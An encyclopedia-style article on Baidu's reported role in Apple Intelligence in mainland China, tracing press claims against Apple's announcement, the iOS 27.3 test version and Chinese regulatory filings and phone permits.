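# Baidu's role in Apple Intelligence in China

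## Apple Intelligence, Baidu and the report of July 2026

In July 2026, Chinese and English-language news outlets, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese search company Baidu was building an AI search feature for Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, on iPhones in mainland China. According to TechNode's *Baidu to power AI search for Apple's Apple Intelligence in China* (2026), the feature would understand images and text and extend what Siri, Apple's voice assistant, could do there, with Alibaba's Qwen models providing the underlying AI. In the test version that Apple released in November, Baidu had a smaller role, supplying the default image search, while Qwen answered questions and generated text.

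Apple announced Apple Intelligence in June 2024 and, according to AppleInsider, released the first features in the United States that October with the iPhone update iOS 18.1. Two years later, on 31 October 2026, Apple announced that mainland Chinese iPhones would get their first features in December, with iOS 27.3. A third test version came out on 1 December, and the Chinese news site 快科技 still expected the finished version that month (*苹果iOS 27.3 Beta 3发布！正式版本月登场 果粉心心念念的国行AI马上来*, 2026). Outsiders therefore know about the Chinese software only from Apple's announcement and the test versions, and Apple could still change a supplier before the release.

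### What runs on the phone and what does not

Apple Intelligence is a set of features in the iPhone's existing apps. Writing Tools rewrites, proofreads or summarises selected text. Clean Up can remove a passer-by from a photo. Live Translation translates messages, phone calls and, through AirPods, in-person conversations. Genmoji creates an emoji from a description. Users can also search their photo library in ordinary sentences and get summaries of long emails and groups of notifications.

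On a mainland iPhone, Apple's own models do this work on the device. 爱范儿's *刚刚，国行 Apple 智能官宣，但满血 SiriAI 还得等* (2026), an explainer from a Chinese technology site also known as ifanr, describes them as versions that Apple customised for the mainland. Because these models run on the phone rather than on a server, they have to be small enough for the phone to store and run. Clean Up uses one model to recognise the object, another to find its edges and a third to fill in the background, according to 爱范儿's *iPhone 国行 AI 真的来了，千问成为 Siri 新搭档* (2026). Live Translation needs a language pack of about 2 GB for each language. In 爱范儿's *实测 iPhone 国行 AI* (2026), a hands-on test, the translation lagged behind speech by less than a second.

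Requests that need wider knowledge or longer writing go to Qwen, which runs on servers. Siri identifies these requests, asks the user's permission to send them and, once the user has signed in with a Qwen or Apple account, shows Qwen's answer on the same screen. Under its arrangement with Apple, Alibaba does not use these requests to train models, target advertising or track people. 爱范儿's testers asked for a four-day itinerary for Jiuzhaigou, a nature reserve in Sichuan. They found that Siri drops the question if the user refuses permission. When they agreed, an answer came in seven or eight seconds, but it was thin and well short of what Qwen's own app produces.

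Some English-language coverage blurs this division. MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026) credits Qwen, with some reported involvement from Baidu, for nearly all the features, including Clean Up and email summaries. Apple's own announcement, quoted in 澎湃新闻's *苹果智能11月4日起对国行iOS用户开放测试，12月正式推出* (2026), gives Qwen a narrower role, saying that Apple built the models behind Apple Intelligence and that Qwen supports some of the features. The hands-on tests are consistent with Apple's account.

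Baidu is used in Visual Intelligence, the feature that helps users find out about what the camera sees. Holding down the camera button brings up three options, which 爱范儿 tried on the day the test version appeared (*连夜实测 iPhone 国行 AI，亮点和槽点都在这了*, 2026). "Ask" sends Qwen a question about the picture, such as which dishes on an English menu suit someone who eats no seafood. "Translate" turns foreign text in the picture into the user's language. "Search" looks for similar pictures, using Baidu by default.

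Baidu is the default, but the testers could also use other search services. With the shopping app Dewu installed, they could search its goods instead, and the options also included an obscure guitar-chord app. They inferred that Apple lets any developer who adapts an app for this feature offer it as a search service.

Not every iPhone in China gets this version. By 爱范儿's account of the rules, the mainland version applies if any one of three things is true:

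- the owner bought the phone in mainland China;
- the phone is in mainland China and its Apple account has a billing address there;
- the phone is in mainland China and has no Apple account signed in.

An American visitor with an American phone and account meets none of these conditions. A Shanghai resident who bought their phone in Shanghai keeps the mainland features on a trip to Paris. The phone must also be an iPhone 15 Pro or a later supported model, with both the device and Siri set to simplified Chinese or English. Support for iPads and Macs awaits separate approvals.

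### Siri and Siri AI

TechNode reported in July that Chinese users would get a better Siri. This is a different product from Siri AI, which Apple had announced five weeks earlier, though a reader could easily have confused the two.

The older Siri sets alarms, gives the weather and answers simple questions. In the mainland test version, it has a new band of coloured light around the edge of the screen and accepts typing as well as speech. If a user asks for an alarm at seven and then changes the time to half past eight, it sets the alarm for half past eight. It can also pass questions to Qwen. But in 爱范儿's test it still failed when given two tasks in one sentence, and the testers judged that its ability to control the phone had not changed.

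Siri AI is the rebuilt assistant for iOS 27. It can read what is on the screen, draw on the user's mail, messages and photos, and carry out tasks across several apps. According to 虎嗅's *苹果AI用起来怎么样？* (2026), a test on an American iPhone, it is based on the third generation of Apple's models, which Apple developed with Google. Two of these run on the phone, with 3 billion and 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and larger ones run on Apple's servers. Apple left Siri AI out of the first mainland release. It added five languages in late October, but Constantin (2026) noted in *Apple confirms its AI features reach China in December, with Qwen* that mainland China was still not on the list.

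The regulatory approval that prompted the July reports covered the older Apple Intelligence features, which Apple had announced two years before. Daring Fireball's *Apple Intelligence OK’d to Launch in China* (2026) pointed this out the same day and noted that the coverage did not settle whether Siri AI would follow. Apple has not released Siri AI in China, so nobody can yet check whether Baidu has a part in it.

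### Baidu, Alibaba and the need for local partners

Baidu, a Beijing company, runs China's best-known search engine, which includes an image search that takes pictures instead of words. It also develops ERNIE, a family of language models. Early press accounts described a large role for Baidu in Apple's plans. MacRumors' *Apple Struggling to Adapt Apple Intelligence for China* (2024), relaying a story in The Information, reported that the two companies were racing to adapt Baidu's most advanced language model and having trouble with it. By about June 2025, the expected role was smaller. BGR's *Apple Intelligence Will Launch In China With Alibaba's New AI Model* reported that Baidu would handle only Visual Intelligence and search, while Alibaba would filter the output of Apple's models.

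ERNIE came up again in March 2026, when Apple mistakenly enabled Apple Intelligence for some mainland users. City News Service described screenshots in which the system answered "ERNIE" when users asked what model it was. This is weak evidence because language models often give wrong answers about which model they are, and an Apple support specialist had no details about the model.

Alibaba, best known for online shopping, makes the Qwen models, which write text, answer questions and interpret pictures, and a related family, Tongyi Wanxiang, which generates images. In China's version of Apple Intelligence, Qwen replaces OpenAI's ChatGPT and Baidu replaces Google. *Apple Intelligence Accidentally Goes Live in China Before Regulatory Approval* (2026) cites the Bloomberg reporter Mark Gurman as saying that picture search on mainland phones still relied on Google at the time of the accidental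 release in March.

Neither ChatGPT nor Google is available in mainland China, and a company must register a generative AI service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before offering it to the public there. Techlicious goes further and says that such services must run on models and infrastructure from locally licensed companies; 9to5Mac likewise says that the law permits only a Chinese AI partner. Taken literally, Techlicious's claim would seem to exclude Apple's own models, which handle most tasks in the mainland version. Apple could not carry over ChatGPT or Google, so it needed a replacement for each.

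| What the user wants | Outside mainland China | Mainland test version, November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewrite, proofread or summarise a text | Apple's models | Apple's models, on the phone |
| Write a new text from an instruction | ChatGPT | Qwen |
| Answer a question that Siri passes on | ChatGPT | Qwen |
| Answer a question about what the camera sees | ChatGPT | Qwen |
| Find pictures like what the camera sees | Google | Baidu, unless the user picks another app |

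The table leaves out Siri AI, which has its own models and no mainland version.

### Three meanings of "AI search"

Strictly speaking, AI search is a search service in which a language model interprets the query or writes an answer from the results, but news reports use the phrase more loosely. On an iPhone it could mean any of three things, and whether the July report was right depends on which one its sources meant.

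The term may refer to image matching. For example, the user supplies a photo of a lamp, and the service returns pictures of similar lamps, or lamps for sale. Finding similar images takes a kind of AI, but no language model has to write anything, and the user draws the conclusions. Under the strict definition, this is image search, not AI search. Baidu supplies this kind of search in the test version.

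It may mean answering a question about a picture, as when the user photographs a jar of skin cream and asks what the main ingredient does. A model that handles both images and text has to recognise the product, interpret the question and write a reply. It may do so from what it learned in training, without a search. Qwen does this in the test version.

Or it may mean that the service looks up current web pages and a language model writes an answer from them. 爱范儿's testers asked Siri what a flight from Guangzhou to Shanghai costs, and Siri showed them Qwen's answer, with a link to Qwen's app. Fares change by the hour, so a model needs fresh data to give a reliable price. This third kind would matter most to a company like Baidu, since a written answer can replace the page of links alongside which a search engine sells advertising.

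TechNode's phrase about understanding images and text best fits the second meaning, and the promised improvement to Siri suggests the third. Other reports are harder to place. *Apple trained its own AI model for China*, published by The Next Web in August, says Baidu's technology handles "search". That is correct for the first meaning but, judging by the November test version, wrong for the other two. 爱范儿's explainer is more exact. It says Baidu works mainly on the picture-matching step, while Qwen understands and writes text.

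### Main events, June 2024 to December 2026

- June 2024: Apple announces Apple Intelligence.
- October 2024: the first features reach iPhones in the United States.
- December 2024: The Information reports that Apple and Baidu are struggling to adapt Baidu's language model.
- March 2026: Apple Intelligence appears on some mainland iPhones by mistake, and Apple withdraws it.
- June 2026: Apple announces Siri AI.
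- 15 July 2026: the CAC publishes its registration of Apple Intelligence, and Alibaba and Baidu each confirm that they are working with Apple.
- 16 July 2026: TechNode reports that Baidu is building AI search for Apple Intelligence.
- Summer 2026: TechNode reports that code in a test version of iOS 27 describes a mainland version with a security mechanism from an unnamed local company.
- 14 September 2026: Apple releases the year's major software updates.
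- 29 September 2026: the iPhone Duo, Apple's folding phone, receives a new network access permit that lists Apple's and Alibaba's models.
- 15 October 2026: Tim Cook, Apple's executive chairman, tells 澎湃新闻 that Apple Intelligence has approval in China.
- 31 October 2026: Apple announces the first mainland features and its partnership with Alibaba.
- 4 November 2026: developers in mainland China begin testing them.
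- 1 December 2026: Apple issues the third test version of iOS 27.3.
- December 2026: Apple's planned date for the public release.

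## What unnamed sources and the companies said

By July 2026 reporters had been writing about Apple and Baidu for more than two years, relying mostly on unnamed sources. They first described Baidu as the likely main partner for Apple's AI in China, but from February 2025 they described it as secondary to Alibaba. The July claim that Baidu was building AI search is part of this later reporting, and much of it was not new.

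### The reports of 2024 and 2025

In March 2024, three months before Apple announced Apple Intelligence, The Wall Street Journal reported that Apple had held preliminary talks with Baidu about using its generative AI in devices sold in China. In June the paper reported that Apple had also talked to Alibaba and to Baichuan, a Beijing start-up. Apple was evidently comparing suppliers, and the talks did not indicate which one it would choose.

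The Information reported that by December 2024 Apple and Baidu were working together but had run into problems. Baidu's models had trouble understanding requests and giving accurate answers. The companies also disagreed over data, because Baidu wanted to store and analyse iPhone users' AI queries and Apple's privacy policies did not allow it.

The dispute is plausible. A developer can improve its models by studying what people ask and where the answers fail, while Apple sells phones partly on the promise that it limits such data collection. Alibaba later accepted terms like those Apple reportedly wanted, under which it does not train its models on iPhone users' requests. But the story came from unnamed people, and it does not establish that Baidu lost the main role because of the dispute, since poor answers alone could have been the reason.

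In February 2025, The Information reported that Apple had turned to Alibaba after Baidu's progress fell short. Within days, Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, confirmed his company's part, telling a conference in Dubai that Apple wanted to use Alibaba's AI in its phones. Baidu stayed in the project. MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Finally Cleared to Launch in China* later summarized the February reports as saying that Alibaba was building the primary system and Baidu was contributing on a smaller scale. By about June 2025, BGR had reported that Baidu's part was Visual Intelligence and search. Baidu's reported work on search for Apple Intelligence had therefore been in print for about a year when it became news in July 2026.

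Apple made a statement in March 2026, after it mistakenly switched on the features for some mainland users. According to City News Service's *Apple says Chinese mainland iPhone AI rollout not official*, the company said it had quickly fixed a software glitch, had not formally launched Apple Intelligence in mainland China, and needed regulatory approval to do so. These comments did not establish whose models those users had briefly accessed.

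### 15 and 16 July 2026

On 15 July the CAC published a list of registered AI services that included Apple's. STAR Market Daily, which belongs to the Chinese financial news agency Cailian Press (财联社), followed at 18:06 Beijing time with a short item, *百度为苹果智能提供AI搜索功能* (2026). Citing people familiar with the matter, it reported that Apple and Baidu would develop AI features for Chinese iPhone users, and that Baidu was concentrating on an AI search feature that would be part of Apple Intelligence and could handle images and text. The sentence about this feature ends oddly, with the claim that it would also "upgrade into the Chinese version of the Siri voice assistant" (literal translation).

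National Business Daily's *国行版苹果AI完成备案* (2026) carried the same news 78 minutes later. Its reporter had also learned it that day from people familiar with the matter. The sentence on the partnership and the words about Baidu's search feature are identical in both items.

TechNode published its version the next morning, just before eleven in Beijing. It covered the partnership, the search feature, images and text, and Siri in the same order. It added that Qwen would provide the underlying AI and that the features were "widely expected" to arrive with the official iOS release in the autumn. TechNode labelled the item as its own reporting. It had run a separate story on Qwen's part the day before, so it needed no new source for the sentence about Qwen.

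Three outlets had now cited sources within seventeen hours, but they probably did not have three different sources. The two Chinese reports share a run of words that two people describing the project independently would not produce. More likely, one person sent the same text to both Chinese reporters, the second paper reworked the first one's item, or both used a third text. In each case, the search claim has a single origin.

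There may have been only one source. Both Chinese outlets use the phrase 知情人士, which can mean one person or several, and TechNode's "sources" may simply be a translation of it. TechNode may have checked the story with its own source, as its label implies, but its report adds nothing about Baidu's work to what the Chinese outlets had already published.

The strange phrase about Siri matters because the two Chinese outlets apply it to different things. In STAR Market Daily, Baidu's search feature handles images and text and turns into the new Siri. National Business Daily starts a new sentence, in which "these features" belong to a suite called Apple Intelligence, handle images and text, and turn into the new Siri. On that reading, the second sentence only explains what Apple Intelligence is, and Baidu contributes only an AI-based search feature.

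Neither version quite works in Chinese, because a feature does not upgrade into an assistant. Someone may have dropped the verb's subject while translating or shortening a longer text. If so, the claim that Baidu would improve Siri could be an editing mistake. This is a guess, and National Business Daily's own headline is evidence against it, because it puts the Siri phrase directly after Baidu's search feature.

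According to MacRumors, Reuters also cited an unnamed source that day, who said Apple's features in China would use models from both Baidu and Alibaba. This may be a second, independent person. But the claim is about models rather than search, so it supports Baidu's involvement in general but adds little to the account of the search feature.

Part of that story could have been worked out from public information. STAR Market Daily itself mentions that on 23 June a blogger had found the name "Baidu Visual Search" in test code for iOS 27. Together with the 2025 reports, this was enough to guess that Baidu would supply image search. Only the claims about text and Siri required an insider.

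The autumn date has the weakest support. Neither Chinese item gives a date, and TechNode attributes its date to general expectation, not to its sources. MacRumors shows how an outsider could infer it. Approval usually comes only a few months before a launch, and Apple releases its main software update in the autumn. The inference was reasonable but wrong, because Apple released that update in September without the mainland features.

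### What Baidu and Alibaba confirmed

Both companies spoke on the record on 15 July to the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper that Alibaba owns. In a passage quoted by Daring Fireball, a Baidu representative said the company was "working with Apple to develop AI features" for the Chinese version of Apple Intelligence.

Alibaba's representative said that Apple would integrate Qwen into Apple Intelligence on iPhones, iPads, Macs and the Vision headset, and that users could generate text and images with it. Alibaba also confirmed its involvement to Reuters.

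Baidu's sentence confirms the partnership but does not mention search, images or Siri, or specify whether Apple would use Baidu's ERNIE models or only its search engine. It also gives no date or terms, so it does not show whether Baidu had conceded on users' queries.

Baidu's reticence may mean that its part was small, since a company with a large part in an Apple product has strong reason to advertise it, as Alibaba did. It is also possible that Baidu and Apple had not settled the details, or that their agreement was stricter about publicity than Alibaba's. The statement alone does not show which explanation is correct.

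Its wording is close to the opening of the two Chinese items, in which Apple and Baidu are to develop AI features for Chinese iPhone users. Perhaps the person familiar with the matter worked at Baidu or had heard from someone who did. The anonymous claim and the official one would then both come from Baidu, so neither could corroborate the other. But the phrase is very ordinary, and the similarity could be chance.

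Baidu had confirmed the partnership the day before TechNode's report, but the claims about the search feature and the better Siri still came only from unnamed sources. TechNode reported all three "according to sources", so its readers could not tell which one Baidu had confirmed.

Other outlets were also imprecise. Daring Fireball wrote in its headline that Apple was "using AI models from Baidu and Alibaba." Reuters' anonymous source had mentioned models, but the Baidu representative in the passage below the headline referred only to features. 9to5Mac expected the agreement to bring the new Siri to China sooner, although the approval covered the older set of features.

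On-the-record statements can also be premature. Alibaba listed four of Apple's operating systems, but Apple is starting with only the iPhone.

### August: a model of Apple's own

In August Reuters reported that Apple had trained its own AI model for the Chinese market, with support from Alibaba. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, carries the story as *Apple trains its own AI model for China market*. Reuters cited several people who declined to be named because the information was sensitive and not public. Neither Apple nor Alibaba responded to requests for comment. According to the story, Apple had until then leaned towards using its Chinese partners' models. Its own model would give Apple more control over how the features behave.

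In July, Reuters' source said that Apple's features would draw on models from Baidu and Alibaba. The August story suggests that an Apple model would do some of that work instead. Both reports can be true if Apple's model does some jobs and the partners' models do others, and Apple later described such a division between itself and Alibaba. Baidu had a smaller role in this arrangement, and The Next Web's version of the August story gives Baidu only "search".

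PhoneArena's *Apple has trained its own AI model for the Chinese market* went further and concluded that Apple would not rely on another company's language model for Apple Intelligence in China. But in the test version, Siri passes its harder questions to Qwen. PhoneArena also noted that nobody had explained what Alibaba's support consisted of. It could have been anything from training data to help with filtering, and outlets' accounts of Apple's October announcement did not clear this up.

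### The reports of October

Bloomberg reported on 14 October that Apple planned to launch its first AI features in China in December. The Chinese news portal ifeng (凤凰网) relayed the story the next morning, Beijing time, in *终于来了 消息称中国苹果AI功能将于12月上线* (2026). People familiar with the plan said that iOS 27.3 would bring the features that Apple had launched in the United States two years before, but not Siri AI. An Apple spokesperson declined to comment.

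These sources were mostly right. About two weeks later, Apple confirmed the month, the version number and the absence of Siri AI. Their one error, at least in ifeng's account, was saying that the launch would also cover iPads and Macs.

The same article says that Apple was working with Baidu on search and on features related to Siri. This claim appears in a passage that opens with "according to earlier news", next to a line about the safety system that Apple had developed with Alibaba. It reads as background and probably goes back to July, so the sources' good record probably doesn't cover it. ChinaTechNews.com's *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026) likewise mentions Baidu only in explaining that Chinese restrictions on foreign AI had forced Apple to find local partners.

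Around midday on 15 October, *苹果AI国内采用双合作伙伴* (2026), from the technology news site 钛媒体 (TMTPost), reported a more specific claim. People familiar with the matter said that Apple would embed Baidu's software services in both Siri and Visual Intelligence. The headline went further and called Baidu "responsible for" the two. Half an hour later the financial portal 东方财富网 (2026) ran the same text and headline, crediting Cailian Press, the agency behind STAR Market Daily. The July and October claims may therefore share a source, which is a reason not to count them separately.

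钛媒体 says the test code from June verified the claim, but the code supports at most half of it. A module called "Baidu Visual Search" is consistent with a Baidu service in Visual Intelligence but has no obvious connection with Siri.

Tim Cook, Apple's executive chairman, was in Shanghai the same day and told 爱范儿 and 澎湃新闻 that Apple had approval to offer the first core features of Apple Intelligence to Chinese users. He was publicly confirming an approval on which Bloomberg had received no comment from Apple's spokesperson. His remark did not concern Baidu's role.

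### Apple's announcement

Apple published its announcement on its Chinese newsroom site on 31 October, when it was still the afternoon of 30 October in California. The company seems to have meant it for a Chinese audience. The Apple Intelligence news list on its American site goes from 27 October to 13 November without including it.

In this text, Apple named Alibaba as a partner. Hüber's *Qwen-Chatbot*, an article for the German technology site ComputerBase, summarises the Chinese announcement and credits the Qwen support to Apple's work with Alibaba, without mentioning Baidu. In English, EconoTimes' *Apple Opens China Developer Beta for Apple Intelligence on Nov. 4* (2026) also describes the launch as coming through Alibaba's Qwen.

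爱范儿 gives a slightly different account. On the morning of the announcement, it wrote that Baidu, after all the rumours, was on the list of partners, with a narrow role in image search, but it did not say whose list this was. The same article cites "relevant channels" for the detail that Apple uses several Qwen models and will update them over time, so 爱范儿 was drawing on more than Apple's published text. Most likely the announcement does not name Baidu and 爱范儿 learned of its role elsewhere, but Apple may have mentioned Baidu in some minor place that other reporters passed over.

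Coverage of the test version followed Apple's emphasis. 凤凰网's *iOS 27.3测试版上线，国行iPhone可体验苹果智能* (2026) describes Apple's work with Alibaba on Qwen and does not mention Baidu. TechNode had put Baidu in its headline in July, but its *Apple Intelligence enters developer beta in China with Qwen integration* (2026) led with Alibaba's model.

This counts most against the July claim about Siri. Chinese users are getting a somewhat better Siri. According to 凤凰网, Apple says it copes better with halting speech and keeps track of a conversation. But the outside help Apple describes for it comes from Qwen. Baidu could still supply something behind the scenes, such as web results, and Siri AI may one day reach China with other partners. In early December, MacDailyNews still expected the public release that month. In none of these accounts up to then had Apple or Baidu publicly said that Baidu had a part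 in Siri.

### The claims and what became of them

| Claim | Who made it | Who confirmed it | Later statements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baidu wanted to keep iPhone users' AI queries | The Information, December 2024, from unnamed people | No company | Alibaba's terms for Qwen fit the position ascribed to Apple |
| Alibaba has the main role and Baidu a smaller one | Press reports, February 2025 | Alibaba, for its own part | Apple's announcement fits |
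| Apple and Baidu are working together | STAR Market Daily, National Business Daily and TechNode, July 2026 | Baidu, 15 July | No contradiction |
| Baidu is building an AI search feature for images and text | The same three outlets | No company | 爱范儿 limits Baidu mainly to image search and assigns text to Qwen |
| Baidu's work will improve Siri | The same three outlets, in unclear wording | No company | Apple describes Qwen as Siri's outside help |
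| The features will arrive with the main iOS release in the autumn | TechNode, as a general expectation | No company | Wrong: Apple set the release for December, with iOS 27.3 |
| The features will use models from both Baidu and Alibaba | A Reuters source, July 2026 | Alibaba, for Qwen | Apple describes its own models and Qwen; a Baidu model remains unconfirmed |
| Apple trained its own model for China with Alibaba's support | Reuters sources, August 2026 | Apple, for having its own models | Alibaba's help with the training remains unexplained |
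| Apple will launch in December without Siri AI | Bloomberg sources, October 2026 | Apple, 31 October | No contradiction |
| Apple will put Baidu's software in Siri and Visual Intelligence | 钛媒体, October 2026, from unnamed people | No company | 爱范儿 supports the part about Visual Intelligence; Apple describes only Qwen in Siri |

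## What government records in China and the United States show

Baidu did not say in its July 2026 statement whether it would supply an AI model or only its search engine. Chinese government records help answer this, because the permit for a phone model lists the registered AI models that the phone uses. Reporters found filing numbers for Apple's model and two of Alibaba's in the September 2026 iPhone permits, but reported none for Baidu.

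### How China approves a generative AI service

The main rules are the interim measures on generative AI, which the CAC and several ministries issued on 13 July 2023. They took effect on 15 August that year, according to the international law firm Latham & Watkins (2023). Their definition of a provider, quoted by the Chinese law firm Han Kun (2023), covers any organisation or person that offers a generative AI service, including through a programming interface (API) that lets other companies' software call the model. Alibaba is therefore a provider when Siri passes a question to Qwen, even if the user never opens an Alibaba app. Baidu would be one too if its ERNIE models wrote answers for the iPhone.

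The filing procedure is for services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, as Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) explains. For a phone maker, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. The company tests its model with banks of questions, following a national standard.
2. It applies through its local cyberspace office.
3. Officials usually test the model as well.
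4. The CAC registers the service and publishes its name.
5. MIIT, the ministry that licenses phones, adds the filing number to the phone's network access permit.
6. After an important update, the company tests the model again.

A company that only builds on someone else's registered model has an easier route. By the end of June 2025, the CAC had registered 439 services, and local offices had recorded another 233 apps or functions that called a registered model, according to MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025).

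Registration has become routine for Chinese companies. The CAC had approved 117 products by March 2024 and 346 by March 2025, and the total has since passed 700, according to China Daily's *Over 700 generative AI large model products complete filing in China*. None of the first 117 products came from abroad, according to GZERO Media's *Why Apple's having a rotten time in China*, which cites The Wall Street Journal.

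It is less clear how much control the government has over updates. The national standard only requires the company to repeat its own safety assessment after an important update. Han Kun adds that older rules on synthetic content also require companies to report changes to their registered algorithms. But *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* says that Apple needs government approval for ongoing updates to the models. If that is right, the requirement could cause repeated delays, since Apple reportedly uses several Qwen models and plans to keep updating them.

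### The safety tests

The current standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has published an English translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). The "T" marks the standard as recommended, and CSET doubts in its introduction that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts. But the standard is meant to support the filing process, so a company that wants to register has good reason to follow it. The many organisations that drafted it included Baidu and Alibaba's cloud company but not Apple.

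The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", ranging from inciting subversion of the state to pornography and harmful false information. Nine are forms of discrimination. The rest include copyright infringement, breaches of privacy, and inaccuracy in sensitive uses such as medical information.

To test for these risks, the company needs at least 2,000 questions covering all 31. It also needs 500 questions that the model must refuse and 500 that it must answer. The questions it must answer have to cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes, among other subjects, so a company cannot pass by making its model refuse everything that sounds political.

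Suppose a phone maker tests a new model on the smallest samples that the standard allows. These results are invented:

| Test | Sample | Pass mark | First attempt | Second attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers free of the 31 risks, judged by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% | 938 (93.8%): pass | 931 (93.1%): pass |
| Answers free of the 31 risks, judged by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% | 915 (91.5%): pass | 908 (90.8%): pass |
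| Refusals of questions the model must refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% | 288 (96%): pass | 283 (94.3%): fail |
| Refusals of questions the model must answer | 300 questions | At most 5% | 21 (7%): fail | 12 (4%): pass |

On the first attempt, the model refuses 21 ordinary questions, which is over the limit of 15. The engineers then train it to answer more freely. It now refuses only 12 ordinary questions, but it answers 17 that it should have refused, and the limit for those is also 15. The model needs another round of training.

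The 90% mark is more lenient than it looks, because it applies to a model's output before any filtering. A model can give unacceptable answers to 100 of the 1,000 questions and still pass. Providers are expected to add filters, including a library of at least 10,000 keywords that they update every week. A model that runs on a phone also needs a security module on the phone to check its output. These pass marks do not show how much Chinese services filter in practice.

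### The CAC notice of 15 July 2026

On 15 July the CAC announced that it had registered seven generative AI services that run on phones, including one from Apple. National Business Daily reported that Apple's Shanghai company, Apple Technology Development (Shanghai), had registered a model called "Apple 智能" (Apple Intelligence) on 8 July for use on Apple phones.

According to Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026), this was the first time the regulator had cleared AI models made specifically for smartphones. The other six companies were Samsung and five Chinese phone makers. Caixin names the fifth Chinese company as Nubia, a ZTE brand, while MLex's *China clears Apple, Samsung on-device AI services for smartphone rollout* (2026) names ZTE itself.

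The notice is the best evidence against the common claim in English-language coverage that Chinese law allows only Chinese companies' models. Apple and Samsung both registered services in their own names. Apple used a Chinese subsidiary, which is different from handing the work to Alibaba or Baidu.

The entry was also an early hint that Apple had trained its own model for China, as Reuters reported in August. But a company can put its name on a service that runs on someone else's model, so readers in July could not tell from the entry whether Apple had trained the model, adapted one of Alibaba's or done some of each.

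The entry covers only phones, which fits Apple's later statement that iPads and Macs still needed approval. As reported, it does not mention any partners, so it is not evidence for the Baidu story published the same day.

### The network access permits of 29 September

The permits are more informative, because MIIT lists in the remarks which registered models a phone carries. *苹果iPhone Duo国行版完成换证，新增Apple智能、通义万象、通义千问大模型备案编号* (2026), from the Chinese financial portal 金融界, reports that Apple's folding phone, the iPhone Duo, received a trial permit on 2 September. On 29 September, MIIT replaced it with one that had three filing numbers in the remarks. MIIT changed the iPhone 18 Pro permit in the same way that day, and the additions reportedly extend back to the iPhone 15 Pro.

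| Filing number | Service | Use in the November test version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shanghai-AppleZhiNeng-202506160057 | Apple Intelligence | Apple's models on the phone |
| ZheJiang-TongYiQianWen-20230901 | Qwen | Questions from Siri and the camera; new text written from an instruction |
| Shanghai-TongYiWanXiang-202410090024 | Tongyi Wanxiang, Alibaba's image model | Probably the pictures that users can request in Writing Tools |

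金融界's article carries a notice that AI generated it from third-party data, so it would be a poor sole source for three long numbers. But 爱范儿 also reported that the remarks listed Apple Intelligence, Qwen and Tongyi Wanxiang, and the South China Morning Post reported the addition of the two Alibaba models. These outlets may all have relied on the same public database entry, which would be fine because the entry is what matters here. None of them reported a number for Baidu.

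The numbers seem to consist of a place, a name and a date. Qwen's would then date from 1 September 2023, about two weeks after the interim measures took effect. Apple's would date from 16 June 2025, but its registration was not completed until 8 July 2026. The earlier date may be when the authorities accepted the application, though this is a guess. If so, Apple's service spent more than a year under review.

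### Why the permits list no Baidu model

The permits do not give a reason for Baidu's absence, so any explanation is an inference. The most likely explanation is that Baidu supplies image search and that image search does not count as generative AI. The national standard defines a generative AI service as one that uses the technology to generate text, pictures, audio, video or other content for the public. Image search only returns existing pictures, so the testers would have no answer to grade.

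Han Kun lists "retrieval and filtering" and "generation and synthesis" as separate types of algorithm under China's rules on recommendation algorithms. Baidu's image search fits the first type much better. If it needed a filing, the number would probably be in the algorithm register, and there would be no reason to put it beside Qwen's in the remarks on a phone permit.

Another possibility is that the iPhone uses a Baidu language model covered by Baidu's own filing. Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, was on the CAC's list by March 2025, and a function that calls a registered model may need only a local record. But MIIT's remarks include Qwen's number even though Alibaba had registered Qwen years before. If ERNIE were doing similar work on the iPhone, its number should be there too. The explanation could still hold if Baidu runs a model behind its search service, where it would not be visible from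 the phone, but nothing in the permits supports this.

Alternatively, Baidu's role may have shrunk. In July, Reuters' unnamed source expected models from both Baidu and Alibaba, and by late September only Alibaba's were on the permits. Apple could have dropped a Baidu model in between. But Baidu's reported role had been small since 2025, so the source may have used "models" loosely. A reduced role is also compatible with the first explanation, because image search may be what was left after Apple chose Qwen for everything else.

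The permits have been a good guide to the software. Each of the three listed services matches something in the November test version, and the one Baidu service that testers found there is of a kind that would not need listing. This counts against the stronger claims about Baidu and Siri. There should be a fourth number if the Baidu services that 钛媒体 expected in Siri included a model answering users' questions, but not if they were ordinary web results.

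These records could change. MIIT changed the iPhone Duo's permit within four weeks of issuing the first one, and it could add a Baidu model later. The standard requires a service that users interact with to publish summary information about the models and algorithms it uses, for example in its service agreement. If a Baidu model ever writes answers in Apple Intelligence, Apple's Chinese terms should therefore reflect it.

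### Why approval took two years

Regulators were not responsible for all of the two years between Apple's announcement and the registration, because Apple also had to choose a partner. MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Faces Complex Approval Process in China* reports that in November 2024 Apple was still talking to several candidates, including Baidu, ByteDance (the owner of TikTok) and the start-up Moonshot. Apple reportedly settled on Alibaba about eight months after the announcement.

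According to the same article, a senior CAC official told the Financial Times that foreign companies bringing their own models faced a "difficult and long process", while those using approved Chinese models would find approval simple and straightforward. An analyst at JP Morgan expected the launch to slip well into the second half of 2025, or later, unless Apple took on several Chinese partners, but even that forecast was optimistic by a year or more.

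Approval was slow even after Apple took on a Chinese partner with an approved model. iClarified's *Apple AI Launch in China Delayed Amid Approval Roadblocks and Trade Tensions* (2025) relays a June 2025 Financial Times report that Apple and Alibaba had submitted several jointly developed products to the CAC earlier that year, and that the applications had stalled. Two people familiar with the matter blamed geopolitical uncertainty. One of them said that Beijing was taking longer over deals with American companies in sensitive fields such as AI, and that the State Council, China's cabinet, had to give final clearance. The State Council was also involved in the trade talks with Washington.

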